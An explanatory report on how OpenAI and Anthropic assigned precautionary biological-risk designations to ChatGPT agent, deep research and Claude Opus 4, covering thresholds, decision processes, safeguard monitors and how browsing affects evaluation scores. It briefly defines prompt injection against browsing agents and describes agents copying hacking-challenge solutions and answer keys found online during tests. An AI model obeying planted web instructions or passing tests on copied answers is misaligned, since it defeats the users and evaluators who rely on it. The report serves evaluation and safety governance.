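# Precautionary biological-risk designations for AI agents, and re-testing when their tools change

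## How a model becomes an agent, and how developers grade its biological risk

A precautionary biological-risk designation is an AI developer's decision to treat a system as dangerous because the developer cannot rule out that it has crossed a danger threshold, roughly the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. In 2025, OpenAI made this decision for ChatGPT agent and Anthropic made it for Claude Opus 4. Neither company had shown that its system had crossed the threshold. Grading is difficult partly because it is unclear whether to grade the model or the product built on it, which the developer can change a good deal without changing the model.

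### What tools add to a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed by training. It takes in text and produces text. By itself, it cannot open a web page, run a program or read a file on someone's computer. To make these actions possible, the developer builds a scaffold, which is software that lets the model call tools and work through many steps, feeding the result of each step back to the model before the next. A model that takes many steps on its own with such tools is an agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had a browser. Its system card, the safety document that accompanies a launch, also describes a terminal, where the model can run code, and connectors, which link it to outside data such as files in Google Drive.

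Two customers can use the same model weights and have quite different products, so it is useful to think about risk in terms of the whole configuration. A configuration is the model together with its tools, its instructions, its reasoning budget (how much computing it may use before it answers), its refusal training, the filters around it and the people who have access.

Suppose a student asks at what temperature a certain strain of baker's yeast grows fastest. A bare model answers from memory. It will probably give a sensible figure for baker's yeast in general, but it may invent one for the strain. With a browser, it can look up the supplier's data sheet and a paper with growth measurements. With a terminal, it can fit a curve to a table of measurements and estimate the best temperature with a margin of error. A connector lets it do the same with the student's own results from a shared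 folder. A larger reasoning budget gives it room to notice that the figures in the paper and the data sheet differ, and to work out why. Looser refusal training makes no difference here, because models aren't trained to refuse questions about yeast.

Refusal training may matter more than anything else on the list when the question is dangerous, because the model may decline a question it could answer. So testers who want to know what a model can do use a helpful-only model, a test version that the developer has trained not to refuse.

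SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that safeguards can keep customers from getting help that a model is capable of giving. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested several versions of OpenAI's current flagship model with the same underlying weights but different safeguards. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard laboratory questions, four versions scored between about 59% and 62%, excluding refused questions, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. On a separate test of whether an agent can evade the screening of DNA orders, the version without safeguards refused no requests, an early version without the biological filters refused 2.1%, and every version with the full production safeguards refused all of them. Readers therefore need a description of the tested configuration to know whether a result measures the model's capability or the help that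 customers can get.

### Why the concern centres on novices

A trained virologist who meant to misuse a known pathogen would gain comparatively little from a chatbot, but far more people have some scientific education and no such training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which then governed how the company handled dangerous capabilities, raises the concern that AI could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace.

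The main obstacle for novices now is the length and difficulty of the work. After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic described the processes involved in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) as knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive and prone to failure, often with one or more bottleneck steps. It concluded that AI would add to the risk mainly by helping over long periods and many exchanges. The company's stricter protections are therefore not meant to stop a user from extracting a single fact that is already common knowledge.

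That conclusion also explains why agents attract attention, since developers build them for long tasks with many steps. An agent might find sources scattered across papers, manuals and suppliers' pages that a novice would not know to look for. It might combine separate steps into one plan and notice where they do not fit together. It might run design software that normally takes training to use, or order materials. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, biological tests cover both the quality of the information a model provides and its use of tools, such as online ordering. All of these possibilities are conjecture until someone measures them, and access to a browser does not give a novice practice at a laboratory bench.

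The quantity to measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. The result depends heavily on what those other resources include.

### The thresholds

OpenAI sets two capability levels for biology. A model reaches the level called High when it can give a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures that help against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

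The 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, so models are compared with a world that had search engines and online journals but no capable chatbots. If the baseline moved forward every year, a developer could compare each model with its predecessor, find a small difference each time and never reach the threshold. The baseline also limits what counts as uplift from an agent with a browser. A novice in 2021 could already open any public web page, so an agent that only fetches pages adds little by this measure. To show uplift, the agent has to find, understand and combine material that the novice could not have managed alone.

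The definition doesn't specify what share of novices a model must enable to count as High. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it could mean 0.01% of them or all of them. This seems a fair complaint, because two people could look at the same trial, in which a handful of participants did much better with AI and the rest did not, and disagree about whether the model met the definition.

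A model can reach OpenAI's next level, Critical capability, in either of two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Or it can complete the full production cycle of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention when connected to tools and equipment. Because the second criterion includes tools, a change of tools could in principle move an unchanged model to the Critical level. Testers have begun to measure parts of this ability. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that an outside firm tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, using benign organisms.

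OpenAI's framework requires strong security controls for a model with High capability, and safeguards against misuse before the company releases the system externally. If a model has Critical capability, the framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards adequate to that level.

Anthropic's equivalent of High in 2025 was CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Crossing it triggers the two standards of ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The Deployment Standard requires protections that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the Security Standard requires protecting the model's weights from theft by most attackers, though not by states that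 specifically target the company. For deployment, Anthropic relies on classifiers, separate AI models that check Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of content, at first only on biological weapons. Anthropic also added later review of conversations, rewards for people who report ways past the filters, and exemptions for vetted users. A further threshold, CBRN-4, concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes.

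Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaces CBRN-3 with a threshold for "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons. It keeps almost the same wording about people with basic technical backgrounds, and Anthropic commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections or better ones. The test for novel weapons is now whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, one of a few hundred or so, whom it would have to recruit if only the AI models of 2023 existed. Anthropic now uses ASL as a label for protections already in place. For future capabilities, it prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue about the risk, because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging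 Face* (2026).

### Who decides

OpenAI's decision process under its 2025 framework starts with scalable evaluations, automated tests that the company runs on every model the framework covers. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that OpenAI uses these tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, which sometimes happen without a major new training run. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. Testers try to match what a determined attacker could get out of the system, so they use the highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds they can find. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because scaffolds and prompting techniques keep improving after the test.

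The scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a deep dive. Deep dives are slower and more expensive. Experts may try to draw harmful help out of the model, outside organisations may run their own assessments, or researchers may set up laboratory studies. No single score decides the outcome, and the group is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

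A Safeguards Report sets out how the planned release could lead to severe harm, which protections guard against each possibility, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or call for stronger safeguards or different terms of release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may do so without the group. Leadership also appoints the group's members. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board itself may reverse a decision or order a different course. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it went to the public.

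Anthropic's procedure in 2025 was formally similar, with a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, before going ahead. The procedure differed in requiring Anthropic's staff to make a positive case that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold. That case had to include tests on versions stripped of safety training and some allowance for the scaffolds a realistic attacker might use. If staff could not make it, the company had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

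### Crossed, not crossed and not ruled out

To say that a model has crossed the threshold, a developer needs evidence that novices would do better with its help. To say that it hasn't, the developer needs to show that the model failed tests a dangerous model would have passed. A model can easily meet neither condition, for instance if it does well on written questions while the laboratory studies are unfinished. The developer can then say only "We cannot rule out that it has crossed", which describes the evidence rather than the model. Anthropic expected this, and noted in its 2025 policy that the uncertainty might last for a substantial period.

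The confusion arises because a developer may apply the same safeguards whether it has found that a model crosses a risk threshold or has only failed to rule that out. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High while stating that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It would be a mistake to read the label as proof of danger or the lack of definitive evidence as proof of safety.

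Anthropic's policy includes the "cannot rule out" case and attaches a consequence to it, whereas OpenAI's framework doesn't list that outcome among the Safety Advisory Group's findings. That list is open-ended, though, and OpenAI also says in the framework that it will start work on safeguards once a system appears likely to cross the threshold. BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* quotes the company's argument for acting early in biology, that waiting for an attack before settling on safeguards would be unacceptable. Precaution also has drawbacks. Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will inevitably block some legitimate work, and they make the model more expensive to run.

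As models improve, it tends to get harder to rule out that they have crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) said so in February 2026 about a different threshold, the one for automated AI research. It still judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but had to rely on assessments that were more subjective than it would have liked.

Further testing can resolve this uncertainty in either direction. In a later cybersecurity case, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification, but that the company had already paused work on Astra that did not meet tighter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*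 (2026) still said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. Two weeks later, after more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet it, given the right tools and access. Anthropic allowed for the opposite result when it released Claude Opus 4, saying that it might return the model to its earlier protections if further evaluation showed that those were enough.

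## The decisions on deep research, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In February 2025, five months before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released deep research, an agent that could browse the web and run code, and rated it below High. Between the two launches, Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under its stricter protections. All three systems combined a newly trained model with the ability to use tools, so identifying what led to each decision takes some care.

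### Deep research: one step below High

Deep research takes a question, searches the internet for sources and writes a report with citations. It ran on an early version of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company trained that version to browse by building new sets of research tasks and rewarding the model for good answers. The model learned to search, click, scroll and read files, do calculations in Python, and combine what it found on many websites.

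Deep research was more than o3 with a browser attached, because OpenAI introduced the tools together with training in how to use them. OpenAI tested the model for dangerous capabilities with browsing on and off. Comparing the results can show how much the browser helps this model, but not how well the model would have used a browser without that training.

The Safety Advisory Group rated deep research Medium in all four risk categories that OpenAI then tracked: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In biology, the agent was rated Medium because it could help experts with operational planning for reproducing a known threat. A High rating would have required it to give meaningful help to novices. OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help, and that it expected them to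 be able to do so soon.

OpenAI used the plural to describe a trend across its models and did not single out the browser as the cause. Being on the cusp carried no set consequence. OpenAI promised more spending on safeguards and harder tests, and urged others to prepare too, for instance by improving the physical security of materials that could contribute to a threat. It gave deep research to Pro subscribers first and did further testing before widening access.

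A High rating would have restricted OpenAI more in February than it did in July. Under the framework in force in February, OpenAI could keep developing a model that scored High with its safeguards in place, but could release only models that scored Medium or below. The framework that replaced it in April lets OpenAI release a High model if the safeguards are strong enough. Nothing in the February system card suggests that the old rule influenced the rating. But because the February "Medium" and the July "High" come from different sets of rules, the change in label doesn't measure how much more dangerous the second agent was.

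### Claude Opus 4: a danger Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic made part of its decision before it had a model to test. It had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to keep the baseline protections, called ASL-2, but the model had improved somewhat on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work. After that launch, Anthropic decided to give its next, most advanced model the ASL-3 protections even if nobody had yet determined that the model needed them. The company wanted the protections ready before it had to depend on them and expected to need practice in getting them right.

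The test results then gave Anthropic a separate reason. Its *System Card* (2025) for the two Claude 4 models explains that most of the company's tests are "rule-out" tests, which a model has to fail before Anthropic will place it below the threshold. To show that a model has crossed the threshold, testers need a "rule-in" test with a much higher bar. That usually means a trial with human participants, which is harder to run. Anthropic concentrated on rule-out tests, and Claude Opus 4 did too well on some of them for the company to place it below the threshold.

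Anthropic interpreted one result on Opus 4 cautiously. In a planning trial with human participants, the model's measured uplift was slightly below the maximum Anthropic had set in advance as acceptable, but the company judged it too close to that limit to rule out the danger.

Anthropic also tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, some of them helpful-only, and reported the best score among them. One team wrote up the findings and another criticised them before the company's leaders decided. Several outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. Overall, the biology results were mixed, with clear gains in some areas and poor performance in other important ones.

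It is less clear whether the decision was voluntary. Anthropic's launch announcement said its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", which suggests the company had a choice. But once the results were in and Anthropic could not rule out the danger, the policy required the higher protections. Only the early preparation seems to have been voluntary. Without it, Anthropic would presumably have had to delay the model until the protections were ready.

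#### What Sonnet 4 says about the cause

On the same day as Claude Opus 4, Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 and left it at ASL-2. Comparing the two models comes closer than anything else in the three decisions to separating the effect of a model from the effect of its tools. Anthropic gave its models search and research tools for the knowledge tests and specialised software for the agentic ones. Participants in the planning trial could use the Claude app's Research feature with either model. If those product features had been enough to cause concern, they should have caused it for Sonnet 4 as well, so the different decisions suggest that the concern came from the model.

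Anthropic listed "enhanced tool use and agentic workflows" among the gains that set Opus 4 apart, along with stronger performance on virus acquisition tasks and more worrying behaviour in sessions with expert testers. A model learns to use tools in training, so it can get better at using them even when the tools stay the same. A developer that checks only whether the list of tools has changed would miss this kind of gain.

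The comparison has weaknesses. For the planning trial, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released model. On two long virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored in a middle range where Anthropic's own procedure calls for more evaluation. The company based its conclusion on all the evidence, including a judgement by testers from the consulting firm Deloitte that Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7. It planned more testing and did not expect the result to change. That may well have been right, but Anthropic relied on judgement as much as on scores to draw the line between the two models.

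#### What Anthropic switched on

Besides the filters on Claude's inputs and outputs, ASL-3 added more than 100 new security controls. These matter for biological risk because a thief who copied the weights could run the model elsewhere without the filters. One control, which Anthropic described as relatively experimental, limits how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are stored. Because a large model's weights take up so much space, copying them out would be slow, giving the security team time to notice a theft and stop it. An employee who needs access to the weights must also give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically.

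Anthropic tested the new filters on Claude Sonnet 3.7 before it needed them, paying outside researchers to look for ways past them. It continued the programme on Opus 4 after that model launched. None of the protections removed a tool from the model.

#### Whether Anthropic ever settled the question

In May, Anthropic called the arrangement a "precautionary, provisional action" and said it was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. It does not appear to have published a conclusion since.

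In August 2025, Anthropic released an updated model, Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) states that this model too was under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure", and refers readers to the May document for the reasons. Anthropic's policy required a new full assessment only for a model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. To qualify, a model had to show a gain on automated tests equivalent to at least four times the effective computing power, or include six months' worth of accumulated improvements in training and technique. Opus 4.1 met neither condition. Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated tests to follow the model's progress, but these could not resolve a question that the much larger set of tests in May had left open.

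In a later post on biological risk, Anthropic still described the activation as a precaution, taken because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training. The company did reach a firm conclusion on a different danger, stating in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by the model itself that Opus 4 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research (Anthropic, 2025).

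Anthropic had little reason to run a study strong enough to clear Opus 4. Such a study would have been slow and expensive, and clearing the model would have let the company remove protections it had already built, from a model that newer ones were about to overtake. The offer to reverse the decision may have been sincere, but Anthropic was unlikely to act on it unless the filters seriously inconvenienced customers.

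### ChatGPT agent: small gains added together

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The product combined deep research with Operator, an earlier agent that used a web browser by viewing the screen and clicking, and added a terminal and connectors. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the underlying model as new but from the same family as o3. As with deep research, customers got different model weights and tools on the same day.

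OpenAI explained the High designation by the improvement over its earlier models, which it said were already on the cusp. It argued that each recent gain might look minor alone but that together such gains could carry a model over the threshold, so it acted on the total instead of waiting for one big step. Suppose a company releases five models in a year, each slightly better at biology than the one before. If the company asks only whether each new model is much more dangerous than the last, the answer will be no each time, although the fifth model may be far more capable than the first.

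This is a good argument against complacency, but it is less helpful for deciding when to act, since it would have applied almost as well to o3 in April. OpenAI also did not identify a particular result that made July the right time.

OpenAI did not give the browser, the terminal or the connectors as the reason either. The card contains some evidence that they mattered. SecureBio found that the agent did better than o3 on tasks that gain a lot from searching and analysing several sources, and roughly as well on tasks that gain little. But deep research could already browse and run Python in February, and OpenAI had also run o3 with browsing without treating it as High. OpenAI found little difference between the new agent and its predecessors in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so more tools did not raise scores in every area.

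Of the possible triggers, OpenAI cited only accumulated gains. New training and new tools both contributed to the latest gain, but the published record does not show how much each contributed. A cleaner test would have run the new model with the old tools, and the old model with the new tools, on the same biology tasks.

OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether the High label covers the product or the model. In the system card, the company decided to treat "this launch" as High, which suggests the whole product, but its staff publicly described the first "model" to receive the classification. The safeguards ought to follow the weights into any other product if the label covers the model, but the same weights with fewer tools might need a separate decision if it covers only the launch.

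The label also covers chemistry, although OpenAI had put biology first in its testing. The company considered biological threats potentially more severe and used the biology results to represent the whole category.

#### What OpenAI switched on

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with biological weapons and to avoid giving detailed, practical help with research that could be used for good or harm. It also added two monitors. A fast one picks out anything related to biology and passes it to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see the response. The monitors cover all of the agent's traffic, including what users type, its calls to outside tools, and its final answers. Agents in particular need their tool calls monitored, because dangerous material may turn up in the middle of a task rather than in the final answer.

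People using the product to pursue a biological threat could lose their accounts, and in extreme cases OpenAI might notify the police. The company was also preparing a less restricted version for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. This version would give detailed answers on dual-use research but still block help with weapons.

These protections went somewhat beyond the definition of High, which concerns novices. The outside specialists OpenAI consulted had also identified a danger from experts who might use the agent to make or modify known threats, so OpenAI designed the safeguards for both groups. OpenAI gave much less detail about the security of the weights than Anthropic had. It listed general measures, such as access control and limits on outgoing data, without specifying which were new or whether they met the standard its framework requires for High models.

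OpenAI limited the tools at launch mostly because of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions on a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. It turned off ChatGPT's memory and restricted what the terminal could fetch from the internet. It relied instead on refusals, monitors and account bans to deal with biological misuse, and left the browser and the terminal in place.

### Which decisions could be undone

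Anthropic wrote that it "may remove or adjust" the protections on Opus 4, but it did not commit to doing so, and it named no date or test for the decision. OpenAI called its approach precautionary but did not call it provisional, and it set no condition for lifting the High designation. It promised only to revisit its assumptions about the threat as circumstances changed, for example if models became unexpectedly capable or if laboratories that do experiments for remote customers became more common.

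This difference follows from the reasons the companies gave. Anthropic acted because it lacked evidence, which further study could in principle have provided. OpenAI acted largely on a trend, which led it to expect that the next model, or the one after it, would cross the threshold. A reassuring study of ChatGPT agent would have weakened the case for the label but done little to change that expectation, so it would make little sense to dismantle the monitors in the meantime.

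OpenAI issued a forecast in February but gave deep research no designation, so it had none to reverse. The July decision did not fully confirm the forecast, because the company still had no definitive evidence that a model had crossed the threshold.

### How people received the decisions

#### ChatGPT agent

Some press coverage presented the precaution as a finding. Nolan (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* that the High classification meant the model could provide meaningful assistance to novices. The article later reports the lack of evidence, quoting OpenAI safety researcher Keren Gu, but someone who read only the headline would think OpenAI had demonstrated a capability it had expressly said it could not demonstrate.

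Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was more worried about the opposite mistake of believing that biological risk was not real because models only repeated what anyone could find with a search engine. That may have been true in 2024, he wrote, but it was "definitely not true today". He admitted that OpenAI could not say for sure whether the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but he thought it would have been deeply irresponsible to release it without strong protections.

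Barak also said he took biology more seriously than nuclear weapons because nuclear and radiological materials are hard to get. Materials are less of an obstacle for biological threats, so safety depends more on how few people have the knowledge and laboratory skills. By Nolan's account, Barak thought that ChatGPT agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice closer to a specialist's. His argument is stronger for knowledge than for skills. Because he relied on the company's own evaluations and the experts it had consulted, a sceptic would want results from people with no stake in the product.

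The warmest response came from Nikki Teran, a consultant to the biology programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, she praised OpenAI for classifying the system as High without waiting for definitive evidence, and for publishing a detailed account of its tests. She presented the decision as a model for other developers but did not endorse the safeguards' performance, which she said would be tested in the coming months. She asked how well the system would resist jailbreaks, how quickly OpenAI would notice a malicious user, and how it would vet researchers who applied for fuller access.

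Those questions had become more pressing because OpenAI's case for safety had changed. Until July, the company could argue that its models were not capable enough to pose a serious biological risk. With ChatGPT agent, it had to argue that its protections made a possibly dangerous model safe. If the monitors failed, OpenAI could no longer rely on the model's limited capabilities to prevent harm.

The same change raises a question about o3, which had been on sale for three months without a High designation. The agent scored much like o3 on many of OpenAI's tests, so if the agent's results were too worrying to dismiss, it is hard to see why o3's were not. OpenAI's best answer is its argument about accumulated gains, since a company that acts on a gradual trend has to start somewhere, and the models just before and after that point will look alike. But this does not explain how OpenAI had concluded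 that o3 didn't need the designation. The similarity between the two models may mean that the High label came late, rather than that the agent didn't need it.

#### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's spokespeople also sounded more certain in interviews than the company did in its documents. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, as saying that someone might try to make a pandemic virus with the model's help, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested this "might be possible". The system card states that Opus 4 still made critical errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding.

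The sharpest criticism was that Anthropic had broken a promise. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, the company committed to defining ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued on launch day that the company had released a model under ASL-3 without doing so. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Since October 2024, the levels had referred to sets of protections, and the company no longer had to define each one in advance. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but pointed out that the original promise was more specific and also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to the next level.

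Anthropic had the stronger argument on substance. It had already described the more dangerous level in its CBRN-4 threshold. Before launch, it tested Opus 4 against that description and concluded that the model was well short of it, though it admitted that its work on the level was still preliminary. Obsolete was right that the original commitment was gone. Anthropic had replaced it with a commitment to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it moved up to a new set of protections, so work that was once due before the move could now be done afterwards.

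The two sides also disagreed about how openly this had happened. Anthropic didn't flag the removal on the main page listing changes to the policy, but did discuss it in a marked-up copy linked from that page. Anthropic rejected the suggestion that it could rewrite its commitments at will, because changes need the approval of its board in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But both bodies belong to Anthropic, and no outside authority could have enforced the earlier text.

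Opus 4's provisional status further complicated the charge. A reader of the EA Forum copy of the article asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its promise, since it had never determined that the model had reached the threshold. Perhaps it had not on a strict reading, but that reading would let a developer postpone its obligations for as long as it left that undecided, which is roughly what happened with Opus 4.

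Anthropic had made another change on 14 May, eight days before the launch. ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand theft by employees who have access to systems that process the weights, or who can request that access. Anthropic still committed to guarding against other employees. The company considered the change minor and argued that stolen weights add little to the danger from amateurs. That is partly reasonable, since a novice is unlikely to steal the weights, but a more skilled thief could publish them for novices to use. Outside attackers also often work through an employee's account, and Anthropic did not disclose how many employees the exception covered.

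The timing raised the suspicion that Anthropic had weakened its standard because it could not meet the old one. No public evidence proves this, and the company may have met the old standard with temporary measures that it did not want to keep. The doubt remains because only Anthropic could check.

Similar complaints followed the 2026 revisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's previous threshold for novel weapons had covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous actors. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might already give such actors significant uplift, but maintained that they did not meet the new threshold.

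## Automated biology tests with and without tools

Automated tests should be the easiest way to find out what tools add to a model, because a developer can run the same fixed set of questions or computer tasks with and without a browser and have software mark most of the answers. OpenAI published a few such comparisons for deep research. For ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 4, the two systems that received precautionary designations, the companies mostly compared the new model with older ones, which reveals less about the effect of tools.

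### Four question sets for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on long-form questions, written with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with expertise in dangerous biological agents. The questions asked for sensitive information about five stages of creating a biological threat. An older OpenAI model marked the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI checked the model's marking against a biosecurity expert's. ChatGPT agent and o3, both with browsing, scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI gave no human score for comparison. Browsing can't have been essential to passing 20%, because a version of deep research without safety training had already done so at every stage in February with browsing off. The safety-trained version refused the questions and scored zero on the practical stages.

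SecureBio supplied 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. The average human score was 40%, and every model OpenAI plotted scored higher, including GPT-4o from 2024. ChatGPT agent did not improve on earlier models, even in a helpful-only version with browsing enabled.

For a third test, OpenAI took 108 multiple-choice questions from the public ProtocolQA set and made them harder by asking for short written answers. Each question describes a published laboratory procedure containing a serious mistake, along with the failed result, and the model has to suggest a fix. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience also took the test. Their median score was 42% and their consensus score was 54%. ChatGPT agent scored higher than any other OpenAI model but below both figures.

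The last set covers tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up from colleagues or by trying a procedure. OpenAI and Gryphon wrote these multiple-choice questions and never published them. All the models beat 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI saw "some uplift from browsing", which is a little surprising because the questions are supposed to be obscure to anyone outside the field. Some of this knowledge may be online.

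The new agent was the best model on one test and no better than its predecessors on another. This fits OpenAI's description of a small step up from models that were already close to the threshold. No single one of the four results clearly justified the High designation.

### Deep research with the browser on and off

In February, OpenAI had reported the effect of browsing on four biology tests of deep research:

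| Test | Effect of browsing | Had anyone published the questions? |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 28% with browsing, 27% without | Yes, as multiple choice |
| Tacit knowledge | 4 points higher | No |
| BioLP-Bench (errors in laboratory protocols) | 2-point difference | Yes |
| WMDP biology (hazardous knowledge, multiple choice) | 3 points higher | Yes |

OpenAI reports that browsing raised the model's score on the tacit-knowledge test, but it lists the scores, 68% and 72%, in an order that implies a loss. Either way, the differences are small. OpenAI made at least three of the comparisons on the safety-trained version of the model, which might have refused some questions whatever tools it had.

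Browsing seems to have helped more on the virology questions. Deep research without safety training scored 62% with browsing on, 21 points above GPT-4o. The answers were not online, so OpenAI attributed part of the performance to other useful information the model found there. But the 21-point gap also reflects other improvements since GPT-4o.

### How a browser can spoil a test

Browsing contamination occurs when an agent with a browser looks up a test question and copies the answer from a page it finds. The page might contain the answer key, the marking rubric or a discussion of the hard questions, any of which can end up online after a test is published. The marking software counts the copied answer as correct, so the developer credits the model with a skill it did not use.

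Before models could browse the internet, developers could prevent much of this problem by keeping test questions out of the training data. A model with a browser can look up answers during the test, so developers need questions whose answers are not on the public internet.

OpenAI's clearest evidence comes from hacking contests, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden string of text. With up to twelve attempts at each challenge, deep research solved 55% of the university-level ones without browsing and 91% with it. This gain may overstate how much browsing improved the model's hacking, because OpenAI found many attempts in which the model had come across crucial steps or complete solutions in write-ups of the same challenge.

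OpenAI then discarded those attempts and calculated how often a single attempt succeeded. The rate with browsing fell from 56.8% to 39% on university-level challenges and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones. This removed most of the browser's apparent benefit, leaving rates within the margin of error of those without browsing. The correction may have lowered the rates slightly too much, since the model might have solved some of the discarded challenges without the hints.

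A similar correction in biology changed how o3 compared with human experts. OpenAI first reported that a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing scored 43% on the ProtocolQA questions, one point above the median scientist. By July, OpenAI had removed more of the contamination and reported that all its models, including o3, scored below the 42% median. In February, the company had taken the one-point gap between deep research's two scores as a sign that contamination mattered little on this test. That may have been true of deep research, but it evidently wasn't safe to assume for o3.

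Training can also contaminate test results. Anthropic found that its models could score very high on a set of computational biology tasks by searching the literature or recalling what they had read in training. The tasks were meant to measure how well models analyze unfamiliar pathogens, so Anthropic did not consider those scores a good guide to the risk it was concerned about.

#### Testing the product or protecting the test

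Switching browsing off prevents a model from finding the answers online, and OpenAI did this when it compared ChatGPT agent with earlier models on hacking contests. But customers get ChatGPT agent with a browser, so a score without one is for a configuration they can't use.

The difficulty is worse in biology, where finding information may be the capability that matters. An agent can help a novice with a failed experiment by working out the solution or by finding it in an old forum post, so a test that blocks the forum will miss real help. Finding the test's answer key doesn't count as real help, because nobody will have posted one for the novice's own experiment. The tester therefore has to decide which pages count as help and which as leaks, and many will fall somewhere in between. For example, OpenAI described hacking attempts in which the model found only a partial write-up, or the solution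 to a different challenge.

OpenAI was working on two remedies in February 2025. It would block sites that contained answers, using classifiers to estimate how much contamination remained, and it would write new tests that had never been online. Another approach is to leave the web open and check what the agent did with it. In *BIABench*, Pan, Panzeri and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 16 image-analysis tasks from published studies, told the agents not to look up the original papers, and then audited the saved record of every run. The agents had used the network only to download software and model weights and, in two runs, to read software documentation. Such audits work only if the tester can see everything the agent does, and checking every run takes time.

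The best solution is probably to use unpublished questions and leave browsing on, since the agent can then find only help that a customer could also find. The virology and tacit-knowledge sets are unpublished. But outsiders can't see the questions to judge how hard or relevant they are. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reviewed several developers' safety reports and found them all weak on providing sample questions and detailed test conditions. Without those conditions, a reader may not know which tools a model had during the test.

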